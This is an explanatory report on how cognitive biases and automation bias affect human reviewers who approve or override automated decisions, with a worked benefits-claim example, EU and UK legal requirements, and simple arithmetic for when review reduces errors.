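# Cognitive Biases and Human Review of Automated Decisions

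## How human review of automated decisions works, and the biases that act on it

In human review of automated decisions, a computer system proposes a decision about a person or a case, and a human has to accept or change it before it takes effect. Banks use this process for loan applications, and welfare agencies use it for claims. Some laws require it, and organisations cite it as a safeguard when asked what happens if the system gets a case wrong.

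How well human review works depends on how the reviewer thinks. Psychologists have documented cognitive biases for half a century. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) defines them as "systemic errors in thinking that nearly all human minds are prone to", and researchers have catalogued roughly 200. Five can affect a review in obvious ways: anchoring, confirmation bias, status quo bias, the sunk cost effect and order effects. The question is whether review can still be a real check when all five act on the same reviewer, often within the same few minutes.

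### One claim, from application to decision

Suppose a benefits office that pays housing support has bought software that estimates how likely a new claim is to fail the eligibility rules. The software was trained on years of claims. A woman whose employer has cut her shifts applies for support, and her claim goes through five steps.

1. The system scores the claim. It compares her form with official records and produces a number from 0 to 100. Hers is 84. The office has drawn its line at 70, and the system flags everything above that line for refusal. Claims below the line go straight to payment.
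2. The case enters a queue with about forty others, all of them flagged for refusal, highest score first.
3. The reviewer opens the case. The reviewer is the employee with the power to accept or change the outcome. At the top of the screen stands the recommendation, "refuse", with the score and one line of explanation: declared income does not match employer records. Below it is the file, with the application form, bank statements, payslips and, on the ninth page, a letter from the employer.
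4. The reviewer decides. Accepting takes one click, because the decision box already contains the word "refuse". An override, meaning any decision that departs from the recommendation, takes a reason code and a written note.
5. The system records the result and the letter goes out. The log holds the recommendation, the reviewer's decision and the time between them.

In this case the recommendation is wrong because the employer's records run two months behind. The file contains everything the reviewer needs to see this, including the letter on page nine, which gives the date the shifts were cut. The claim now depends on whether she reads that far, and whether she accepts the letter's explanation or dismisses it as an excuse.

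The log does not record whether the decision was right, so unless the woman appeals, her refusal will look the same as the correct ones. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argue in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that people rarely discover the biases in their own judgement because they do not naturally keep the records that would reveal them. Even a reviewer with ten years in the job may have had very little feedback on whether their decisions were right.

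### Approval, monitoring and audit

The office requires a person to approve each refusal before it takes effect. It could instead send refusals automatically while a supervisor watches the flow of cases and steps in when something looks wrong. Or it could let the system run unattended and have auditors check a sample of finished cases every few months to count the mistakes.

These arrangements fail in different ways. Under approval, a wrong refusal takes effect only if a reviewer agrees to it, while under monitoring it takes effect if a supervisor fails to notice it. With an audit, the woman who was refused has already missed her rent by the time anyone looks at her case, but the auditor has no queue to clear and can spend an afternoon on one file.

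The main subject here is approval of each decision, because it is meant to provide a check on every flagged case. Monitoring and audit come in where they help to test or repair approval. The line between approval and monitoring is not sharp, though. A reviewer who clears each case in twenty seconds is formally approving decisions, but in practice she is monitoring them and hoping to notice the unusual ones.

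### Five biases and where they enter

*BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) sorts biases by the stage of a decision at which they act, using five stages that run from how information reaches a person to the decision itself. It puts anchoring at the first stage and status quo bias at the last, which fits the benefits office well.

Anchoring is the tendency for the first value or answer a person sees to pull their final judgement towards it. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it showed. They then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop on 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop on 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

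In the office, the anchor is the 84 together with the word "refuse". The reviewer sees it at step 3, before reading any of the file. Unlike the wheel's number, the 84 carries some information, so a sensible reviewer ought to move some way towards it. The error lies in moving too far, or in not moving back far enough once the letter turns up, and this is much harder to spot from outside than the influence of the wheel's number on an estimate.

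People can also anchor on something other than a machine's output. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. The median answer was 2,250 among students who saw the sequence starting with 8, and 512 among those who saw it starting with 1. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had anchored on their own first few multiplications. A reviewer who never saw the machine's score could similarly anchor on the first page of the file.

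Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and weigh evidence in ways that favour an answer already in mind. In a classic 1979 demonstration, Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 Stanford undergraduates, half of them firmly for capital punishment and half firmly against. Each student read two invented studies, one concluding that executions deter murder and the other that they do not. The students rated how well each study was conducted on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters rated the deterrence study 3.1 points higher than the other, and opponents rated it 1.8 points lower.

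Guess and Coppock (2020) reran the 1979 experiment's design with 118 people online and got almost the same pattern. But they reject the original's more famous conclusion, that mixed evidence pushes supporters and opponents further apart. The 1979 experiment had no comparison group because it gave everyone the same mixture of evidence. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people received for each side, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence.

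Confirmation bias can affect the reviewer between steps 3 and 4, as she reads. She may stop at the bank statements because they seem to settle the matter, or she may read the employer's letter but discount it as something an employer would write for a friend. Even if she discounts the letter, it can still shift her view a little, so showing it to her can help. If contrary evidence always hardened people's views, the letter would make her more certain she was right.

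Status quo bias is a preference for the option that stands unless someone acts. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, asked students to imagine investing an inheritance. When none of the four investments was the status quo, 32% chose municipal bonds. When the inheritance was already in those bonds, 47% chose them, and when it was already in something else, 21% did. Participants were told that switching would cost almost nothing. Some of these groups were tiny (the 47% is nine people out of nineteen), so the pooled estimate across all their questions is a better guide. By that estimate, two options that would split a neutral vote evenly split about 59 to 41 when one is the status quo. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the scenarios in two experiments with just over 300 Americans in each. They found strong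 support for the bias in three, including the inheritance, but not in a choice of car colour.

The bias acts at step 4, where the box already contains "refuse", but it can also favour granting support. If the woman had been receiving support for a year, her monthly payment would be a competing status quo, and a form that continued it unless the reviewer intervened would favour paying her. Whoever designs the form therefore influences which outcome the bias favours. Asking reviewers whether they feel the bias is unlikely to help, because Samuelson and Zeckhauser's participants readily accepted that people in general had behaved this way but were a little sceptical that they had done so themselves.

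The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue a course of action because of what one has already invested in it. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked people to imagine being the president of an airline company developing a plane that radar cannot detect, just as a competitor starts selling a better and cheaper one. When the project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 people would spend the remaining money to finish it. Only 10 of 60 people would spend their last million dollars to start such a project. The effect also appeared with real purchases. People who had paid full price for a theatre season ticket used more tickets in the first half of the season than people who had been randomly given a discount by the box office, though the gap disappeared in the second half.

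The sunk cost effect could bias the reviewer, who has spent half an hour assembling the grounds for refusal when she turns to page nine. It could also bias her manager, who paid for the system and has to decide, after some months of step 5, whether to switch it off. The manager's case closely resembles the classic experiments. The reviewer's is less certain, because she has put in time and effort rather than money. FORRT's *Sunk‐Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate a study of that kind of investment, and it failed. But *Mixed evidence for the hypothesis that sunk cost effects are weaker* (Chambers, 2023) describes a replication that gave only mixed support to the idea that the effect is weaker for time than for money. The reviewer's half hour may therefore bias her, but we can't assume that it does.

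An order effect is a change in judgement caused by the sequence in which evidence or cases arrive. In work published in 1992, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn gave people the same favourable and unfavourable evidence in opposite orders. People who revised their opinion after each item tended to reach a final opinion closer to the evidence they received last. Memory complicates this because, as Gulati and colleagues note, people remember the start and end of a list better than the middle.

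The office has to worry about the order of items within a case and the order of cases in the queue. Within a case, at step 3, the recommendation comes first and the letter comes ninth. Across cases, at step 2, if the woman's claim is thirtieth in the queue and the previous twenty-nine refusals all looked correct, the reviewer opens her file in a different frame of mind than at nine o'clock.

None of these demonstrations involved a machine giving advice, and most of the participants were students answering questions about imaginary situations. Gulati and colleagues say it is unclear whether such biases are as strong when people deal with AI systems. Boonprakong (2025), in *Quantifying and Understanding the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Human-Computer Interaction*, found that they do not appear in every person or every context. Designers can use the classic experiments to decide which biases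 to look for, but they need evidence from real reviews to know how large each effect is.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

The evidence closest to the benefits office example is usually described as evidence of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. Unlike the five biases above, automation bias names a result, which can have several causes. If the reviewer refuses the woman's claim, the log records the same click whether the reviewer was anchored by the 84, stopped reading once the income mismatch seemed to settle the claim, or had doubts but could not face writing the note.

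Reviewers accept automated recommendations for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Hiding the system's score may help a reviewer who anchors on it, but it does little for one who accepts recommendations because overriding them is a nuisance. Acceptance can also be reasonable rather than biased, if the system is usually right and the file contains little information. The concern is overreliance, which means accepting a recommendation that is wrong.

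The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with contributions from more than 100 experts, treats automation bias with AI tools as an established finding, in medical diagnosis among other settings. It describes two kinds of error, both known from older work on aviation and monitoring tasks. People overlook problems that the automated system fails to flag, and they act on incorrect advice. Refusing the woman's claim would be the second kind of error. The first kind would occur if the file also showed that she qualified for a disability supplement, but the reviewer never thought to look because the system had no rule for spotting it.

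In the largest experiment they single out, 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had more favourable attitudes towards AI. The extra-effort condition is worryingly similar to step 4 in the office, where one answer takes a click and the other requires writing a paragraph.

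Much less is settled about how strong the bias is and how long it lasts. Bengio and colleagues say that both appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the outcome. An office may therefore be able to reduce the bias by redesigning its screen or changing who answers for a wrong refusal. They also cite research showing that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they treat it later, so a new reviewer's first week may influence her more than her training manual. A reviewer who relies on the score every day may also slowly lose the skill she was put there to use. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without assistance was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI support.

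The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting or discounting good advice because it comes from a machine. Boonprakong mentions one source of this aversion: the black-box design of AI systems can make users mistrust a prediction. For example, a reviewer who sees the system make a silly mistake on Monday might override correct refusals for the rest of the week, paying people who do not qualify while eligible claimants wait behind them.

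The same five biases can lead to either automation bias or algorithm aversion, so the two errors don't belong to separate types of reviewer, the trusting and the suspicious. A reviewer who has decided that the software is useless will read each file looking for proof, which is confirmation bias just as much as reading it for grounds to refuse. A high number of overrides therefore isn't evidence of good review. A reviewer who overrode every recommendation would approve the claim of the woman whose shifts were cut, but also every claim the system had rightly turned down.

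## Setting a standard for meaningful review

An organisation can only judge whether its review works if it knows what the review is meant to achieve. The law is the natural place to start, since it is often the reason for having a reviewer. European and British law specify when a person has to be involved and what powers that person needs, but not how many wrong recommendations the person has to catch, so the organisation also needs a standard it can measure.

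### What data protection law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as refusing someone housing support does. The article allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

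The CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court, made it much harder for an office to get around the word "solely" by putting a clerk between the software and the letter and arguing that the clerk made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA for the data behind that information, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

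The court held that SCHUFA's production of the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. It relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refuse consumers with low scores a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't know how the score works.

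That loophole depends on three parties being involved, and a benefits office that runs its own scoring software is in a different position. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, nevertheless read the ruling broadly. They take the test to be whether the final decision rests decisively on the automated one, even if the person responsible has full power to decide otherwise. On that reading, the reviewer's power to override would not be enough to keep the office outside Article 22.

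Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act sets no numerical threshold for "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision comes from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can also make regulations specifying which kinds of cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

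These rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They also made failing the test less serious. Under the old rules, an office whose reviewer was a formality would have needed one of the narrow exceptions. Now it can often decide automatically, as long as it informs people, lets them respond and gives them a way to reach a human and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

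*What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean*, a commentary for employers from the legal directory Chambers, gives a practical reading of the British test. The person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The reviewer in the benefits office meets both conditions. Under the commentary's reading, involvement must also be "active and genuine", which is much harder to establish from a log that contains only a click and a time. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

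### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act approaches review from the side of the product. Its oversight rule, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces in full, applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that covers uses such as credit scoring, education and public services. The companies that develop these systems, which the Act calls providers, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people doing the overseeing must be able to:

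- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- stop the system.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera feed, two people must normally confirm each match.

The AI Act's high-risk rules, including Article 14, do not yet apply to a benefits office. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law signed in July 2026, set a new start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms that date. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the start date are covered only if their design changes significantly,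 but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't. An office that installed its software in 2026 and made no significant design changes could therefore wait until 2030 before Article 14 applied to it. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the list is odd because automation bias is the only psychological bias named in the whole Act. As far as they know, this is also the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The legislative history contains almost no explanation for the choice. Reviewers are probably subject to other biases too, including confirmation bias and algorithm aversion, and how these biases affect each other is poorly understood.

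The omission matters less for some biases than for others. The Act defines automation bias as a tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on the output. On a generous reading, that covers a reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation because of anchoring or the pre-filled "refuse". But it does not cover a reviewer who wrongly overrides a recommendation, and Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act may even encourage wrongful overrides. A provider that wants to be seen fighting automation bias has a reason to build a system that presents its own output as doubtful and prompts people to correct it too often. This harms the office and the people whose cases the reviewer gets wrong.

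Their other main complaint concerns who has to act. Article 14 requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention the bias, even though it occurs among the deployer's staff. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training, the working environment and how far reviewers answer for their decisions. In the benefits office, the software company could add a warning about over-reliance to the top of every file, but it could not reduce the caseload of forty files.

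Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that companies will treat the duty as a simple notification requirement, so many providers may well supply only a warning. They argue against that reading because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a measure that doesn't make reviewers more aware isn't effective. They also think deployers share the duty wherever deployers control the causes. Both arguments are interpretations of a text with so little detail that a court could disagree.

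Enforcement would be difficult even if courts agreed, because a single wrong refusal will rarely be enough to show automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that courts will have to rely on expert witnesses to examine the conditions of the review, for example by checking time stamps for signs of inattention. They suggest that the technical standards now being written under the Act refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the standards cover every relevant bias and can change with the evidence.

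### Twelve mistaken assumptions

An office can satisfy most of these requirements on paper and still have a review that catches very little. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has collected the beliefs that lead organisations into this position. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve:

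1. The system will operate only under the conditions its designers planned for.
2. It will hand control to a person when a case is unusual.
3. Automation does not influence human judgement.
4. A decision is not automated if a person supervises the system.
5. The person has the authority to decide.
6. Systems that combine people and machines work better.
7. The person has adequate means to override the system.
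8. Transparency and explanations improve oversight.
9. Oversight can make up for the system's shortcomings.
10. The person knows what to do.
11. The person is able to do it.
12. The person has intentions that fit the role.

The EDPS illustrates each assumption with an example, usually a case in which the assumption did not hold. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Client advisers had the authority to change the category, but little of it in practice. They had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and in some offices local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

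Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, and they had the power and understanding to intervene. But according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, many processed the notices without proper review, under performance targets that rewarded the number of notices issued over their accuracy.

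Cases like these show that an assumption can fail, but not how often. A study the EDPS describes comes closer to measuring this for one such assumption. In experiments with 1,400 hiring and lending professionals, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave some participants recommendations from a system designed to reduce discrimination and others recommendations from a system that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An office that relies on its reviewers to correct a discriminatory system therefore makes a big assumption about what they will want to correct.

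The EDPS draws on work by Sterz and colleagues to set out four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override and intentions that suit the role. These make a good checklist for a new review, and an office that fails one can fix it before going further. But an office can meet all four and still have a reviewer who anchors on the system's score and doesn't read the whole file. The conditions describe what goes into a review and don't measure the quality of the resulting decision, which is what matters to the claimant.

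### Better than the system, or no worse than the person

The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. Judging improvement requires a comparison. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) proposes that oversight may count as successful if the person and the system together do either better than the system alone or no worse than the person would have done without help.

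The same review can meet one of these standards and fail the other. Suppose reviewers working without the software decide 85% of claims correctly, the software alone gets 95% right, and reviewers using it get 90% right. The review is more accurate than the reviewers would be unaided, but less accurate than the software alone. Now suppose a change in the employer records lowers the software's accuracy to 70%, and that of reviewers using it to 80%. The reviewers now improve on the software by ten points, but claimants would be better off if the office switched it off. Something similar happened to the physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' study, who scored below the system when it was reliable and below their own unaided level as it deteriorated.

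The two criteria also require different review designs. To beat a system that is right 95% of the time, a manager should tell reviewers to override it rarely, and only when they have clear evidence. To ensure that results never fall below what people could achieve alone, the manager should tell reviewers to reach their own answer and stick to it. No reviewer can fully follow both instructions without knowing whether the system is currently performing well.

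The right comparison depends on what the office would do without the review. If it would let the software send refusals automatically, the review has to beat the software. If it would go back to deciding claims by hand, the review has to match the unaided reviewers. An office that could do either should compare the review with the better of the two, which is a demanding standard.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published the best-known synthesis of the evidence, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. It used that demanding standard, comparing the combination with the better of the two alone. On average the combination did worse than the better of the two, although it did better than people alone. The losses occurred in decision-making tasks, and the combination did relatively better on tasks that involved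 creating something. Combining the two helped when people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better.

The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the averages describe systems several generations old and should not be read as a forecast for any current one. The finding that results depend on whether the human or the system is better to begin with will probably hold for longer, because simple arithmetic gives a reason to expect it.

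### The break-even rule

Consider a decision with only two possible outcomes, such as refusing or paying a claim. Three numbers determine whether a review reduces errors:

- *e*, the error rate, is the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong.
- *h*, the catch rate, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides.
- *f*, the false override rate, is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overrides.

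Without review, the error rate is simply *e*. With review, each override of a wrong recommendation removes an error, since there is only one other answer and it must be the right one. This removes *h* × *e*. Each override of a right recommendation creates an error, which adds *f* × (1 − *e*). The error rate after review is therefore

*e* − *h* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*),

and the review reduces errors only if

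*h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

Suppose software flags 10,000 claims for refusal and 5% of its recommendations are wrong, so 500 people should be paid and 9,500 should not. Reviewers catch 40% of the wrong refusals, which corrects 200 errors. They overturn only 3% of the correct refusals, but that adds 285 errors. The review therefore makes the decisions less accurate, raising the total number of errors from 500 to 585.

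To break even, the reviewers would have to catch 57% of the wrong refusals at the same false override rate, or keep catching 40% and cut their false override rate to about 2.1%. In general, the catch rate must be at least (1 − *e*)/*e* times the false override rate, where *e* is the system's error rate. That multiple is 19 when *e* is 5% and 99 when it is 1%.

The table applies the same reviewers, with a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 3%, to systems of different quality.

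| Share of recommendations wrong | Errors without review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 297 | 357 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| 7% | 700 | 280 | 279 | 699 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 240 | 1,440 |

These reviewers help when the system's error rate is above about 7% and do harm when it is lower. A software upgrade can therefore make a useful review harmful even if the reviewers work exactly as before. Real reviewers might also change how they work when errors become rarer, so the office should measure *h* and *f* again after an upgrade.

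The same table gives a reason to keep a review that fails the test under normal conditions. At a 5% error rate, the reviewers add 85 errors per 10,000 claims, but if a fault raises the error rate to 20%, they remove 560. Over time, they would remove more errors than they add if the system were in that broken state a little more than 13% of the time. It is reasonable to want review as insurance against such failures, but this assumes that the reviewers will catch the same share of errors when the system fails, including kinds they have never seen. An office that makes this argument ought to test its reviewers on those errors.

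The rule has limits. If a decision, such as how much to pay each month, has more than two outcomes, an override can replace one wrong answer with another, so a review needs a higher catch rate to break even. The rule also covers only the cases that reach the reviewer. In the benefits office, claims that score below 70 go straight to payment, so even a perfect reviewer of refusals would miss any wrong payments among them.

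It also assumes that someone can tell which recommendations were wrong. For the woman whose shifts were cut, the employer's letter is enough to tell. Laux and Ruschemeier give a harder example from hiring. A provider promises that its software will select candidates from every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The software then picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. This is unfair by the provider's measure, but the employer may judge the process fair, and a court would apply discrimination law rather than the provider's threshold. Where people disagree about the right answer, an office has to decide whose answer counts before it can calculate *h* and *f*.

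### When one error is worse than the other

The calculation so far treats a wrong refusal and a wrong payment as equally bad, and few people would agree with that. A wrong refusal can cost someone their home, while a wrong payment costs the office money, some of which it may get back. Let *W* be the cost of a wrong refusal and *P* the cost of a wrong payment. The review does more good than harm if

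*h* × *e* × *W* > *f* × (1 − *e*) × *P*.

In the example, the reviewers prevent 200 wrong refusals and cause 285 wrong payments, so the review is worthwhile if a wrong refusal is at least 1.43 times as bad as a wrong payment. Most people would probably put the ratio well above that, which would make the review good even though it raised total errors from 500 to 585. If the software had recommended payments instead, the reviewers' mistakes would have been wrong refusals, and the same catch and false override rates would look very bad.

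The calculation can also include reviewers' time. Suppose the office counts a wrong payment as a loss of €1,000 and a wrong refusal as a loss of €3,000. The 200 rescued claims are then worth €600,000 and the 285 wrong payments cost €285,000, a net gain of €315,000, or €31.50 for each of the 10,000 claims. If a review costs more than this in staff time and delay, the money would be better spent on improving the software or speeding up appeals.

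Choosing the ratio is a political decision. An office should write down its ratio before it measures its reviewers, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick whichever ratio makes the review look good.

Human review may also serve purposes other than accuracy. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act's treatment of automation bias can be understood as a decision to tolerate some human error in order to keep power away from machines. A claimant may also feel that a person owes her a hearing, whatever the error rate. These are serious reasons to involve a human, but an office that relies on them should say so openly. It should not tell claimants that the reviewer protects them from the system's mistakes unless it has checked that she does.

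### What the acceptance rate can tell an office

Most offices don't know their catch rate or false override rate, since measuring either takes deliberate testing. They do know how often reviewers accept the recommendation, because the log contains it. A high acceptance rate could mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping, as critics conclude, or that the software is good, as managers conclude.

It proves neither. Suppose three reviewers each handle the same 10,000 claims, 500 of which have a wrong recommendation. The first makes no mistakes, the second is the reviewer from the worked example, and the third overrides every twentieth case without reading the files, to look busy.

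| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Acceptance rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 500 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 |
| Worked example | 200 | 285 | 95.2% | 585 |
| Every twentieth case | about 25 | about 475 | 95.0% | about 950 |

These reviewers look the same in the log. This complicates the test in the SCHUFA case, where the court gave weight to the finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is low. That pattern would appear whether a bank's staff never think about the score or examine every file and find that the score is nearly always right.

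The acceptance rate is more useful when the office knows roughly how often the system is wrong. If reviewers accept 99.9% of 10,000 recommendations, they override ten. If about 500 of the recommendations were wrong, the reviewers caught only about 2% of the errors, even if every override was correct. The office can conclude from the log and its error estimate that this review is not working as a check.

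## How a recommendation shapes the reading of a case: anchoring and confirmation bias

An acceptance rate doesn't show what a reviewer did with a file before deciding. The reviewer in the benefits office sees the word "refuse" and the score of 84 before anything else. From then on, anchoring can keep her judgment close to the score, and confirmation bias can affect which pages she reads and how she interprets them.

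### From a starting answer to a one-sided search

Because the reviewer starts with the software's recommendation, she looks for a reason to depart from it instead of working out from the file whether this woman qualifies for support.

She will usually move a little from 84. The bank statements look tidy, so perhaps it is too high. But each further adjustment takes effort, and she tends to stop at the first view she could defend, which is closer to 84 than the view she would have reached after a full reading. Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, treat anchoring on an AI's answer as this kind of insufficient adjustment. They build on a model by Lieder and colleagues in which stopping early is a rational trade-off between time and accuracy, and on work by Epley and Gilovich, who argue that time pressure and mental load both contribute to insufficient adjustment.

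If that is right, a reviewer with forty files may be using her time sensibly from her own point of view. She will probably never hear about a wrong refusal, so she would notice no benefit from spending another ten minutes on the file, although the claimant would badly want her to. The same score should also influence her more on a busy afternoon than on a quiet one, which is why Rastogi and colleagues went on to test extra time as a remedy.

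A reviewer who half believes that the claim should fail will then look for undeclared wages, and she soon finds that the declared income does not match the employer's records. The system flagged the claim because of that same mismatch, so she counts one fact twice when she treats it as confirmation. She is now less likely to keep reading and may miss the letter on page nine that explains the mismatch.

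### How much weight advice deserves

Some movement towards good advice is reasonable, so the question is how much. Researchers measure how far people follow advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) / (advice − own first estimate)

Suppose a reviewer rates the risk that a claim fails the rules on a scale from 0 to 10. She reads the file and says 4. She then sees the system's rating, 8, and settles on 7. Her weight of advice is (7 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.75, which means she moved three quarters of the way towards the system's rating. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it, and a negative weight would mean she moved away from it. The ratio is undefined if the advice equals her first estimate, because the denominator is then zero.

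The formula for weight of advice requires an estimate that the reviewer made before seeing the advice. The benefits office has no such estimates because the score is at the top of the screen when the file opens, so nobody can calculate the weight of advice from its log. For yes-or-no decisions, the nearest equivalent is how often people change their answer when the advice contradicts it, which also requires a first answer.

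Whether 0.75 is too high depends on how good the system is. If neither the reviewer nor the system leans consistently in one direction, and their errors are independent, the best weight for the advice is

(reviewer's error)² / ((reviewer's error)² + (system's error)²),

where "error" means the typical size of a miss. If they are equally accurate, the right weight is 0.5. If the system's typical miss is half the size of the reviewer's, it is 0.8. A weight of 0.75 is right when the reviewer's misses are about 1.7 times as large as the system's. With an equally accurate system, the same 0.75 would be too much, even on days when the final answer turned out well. Independence is a strong assumption here: if the reviewer and the software both rely on employer records that run two months behind, they will often agree because they share a mistake.

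People can give a recommendation too much weight or too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI tool that outperformed two thirds of the radiologists. Seeing the tool's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, and they frequently overrode its high-confidence predictions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports a similar result from a trial by Goh and colleagues in which fifty physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that some physicians may have anchored on their own first diagnosis and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but they did not test this.

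A decision to refuse or pay is easier to work out with odds. If 5% of the system's refusals are wrong, as assumed earlier, the reviewer should put the odds that refusing is right at 19 to 1 before she reads anything. She then finds the employer's letter. If such a letter appears in 60 of every 100 wrongly flagged files but only 1 of every 100 rightly flagged ones, it is 60 times as likely when the refusal is wrong, and the odds become 19 to 60. The chance that refusing is right has dropped from 95% to 24%, so she should override the refusal.

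This is Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, and Rastogi and colleagues use a Bayesian framework to model how biases distort decisions made with AI. The same numbers show how a reviewer can begin with a perfectly reasonable belief in the system and still end up refusing the claim:

| What the reviewer does | Odds that refusing is right | Chance that refusing is right |
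|---|---|---|
| Gives the letter its full weight | 19 to 60 | 24% |
| Suspects a favour from the employer, and treats the letter as 8 times as likely instead of 60 | 19 to 8 | 70% |
| Gives the letter its full weight, but counts the income mismatch again as new evidence worth 10 to 1 | 190 to 60 | 76% |

None of these reviewers trusts the software too much at the start. They would also make the same decision on most files, because most files contain nothing that contradicts the recommendation. Their decisions differ only when the recommendation is wrong and the file contains evidence of the error, so researchers have to give people wrong advice on purpose to observe the bias.

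### Experience and training as protection

The best-known experiment of this kind is Dratsch and colleagues' 2023 study of mammograms, which Sánchez describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each image, the researchers chose a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

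| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these images wrong. The size of the drop in accuracy is a poor guide to hospital practice. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the test images, far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The drop also includes the help radiologists got from right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones, so it overstates the harm.

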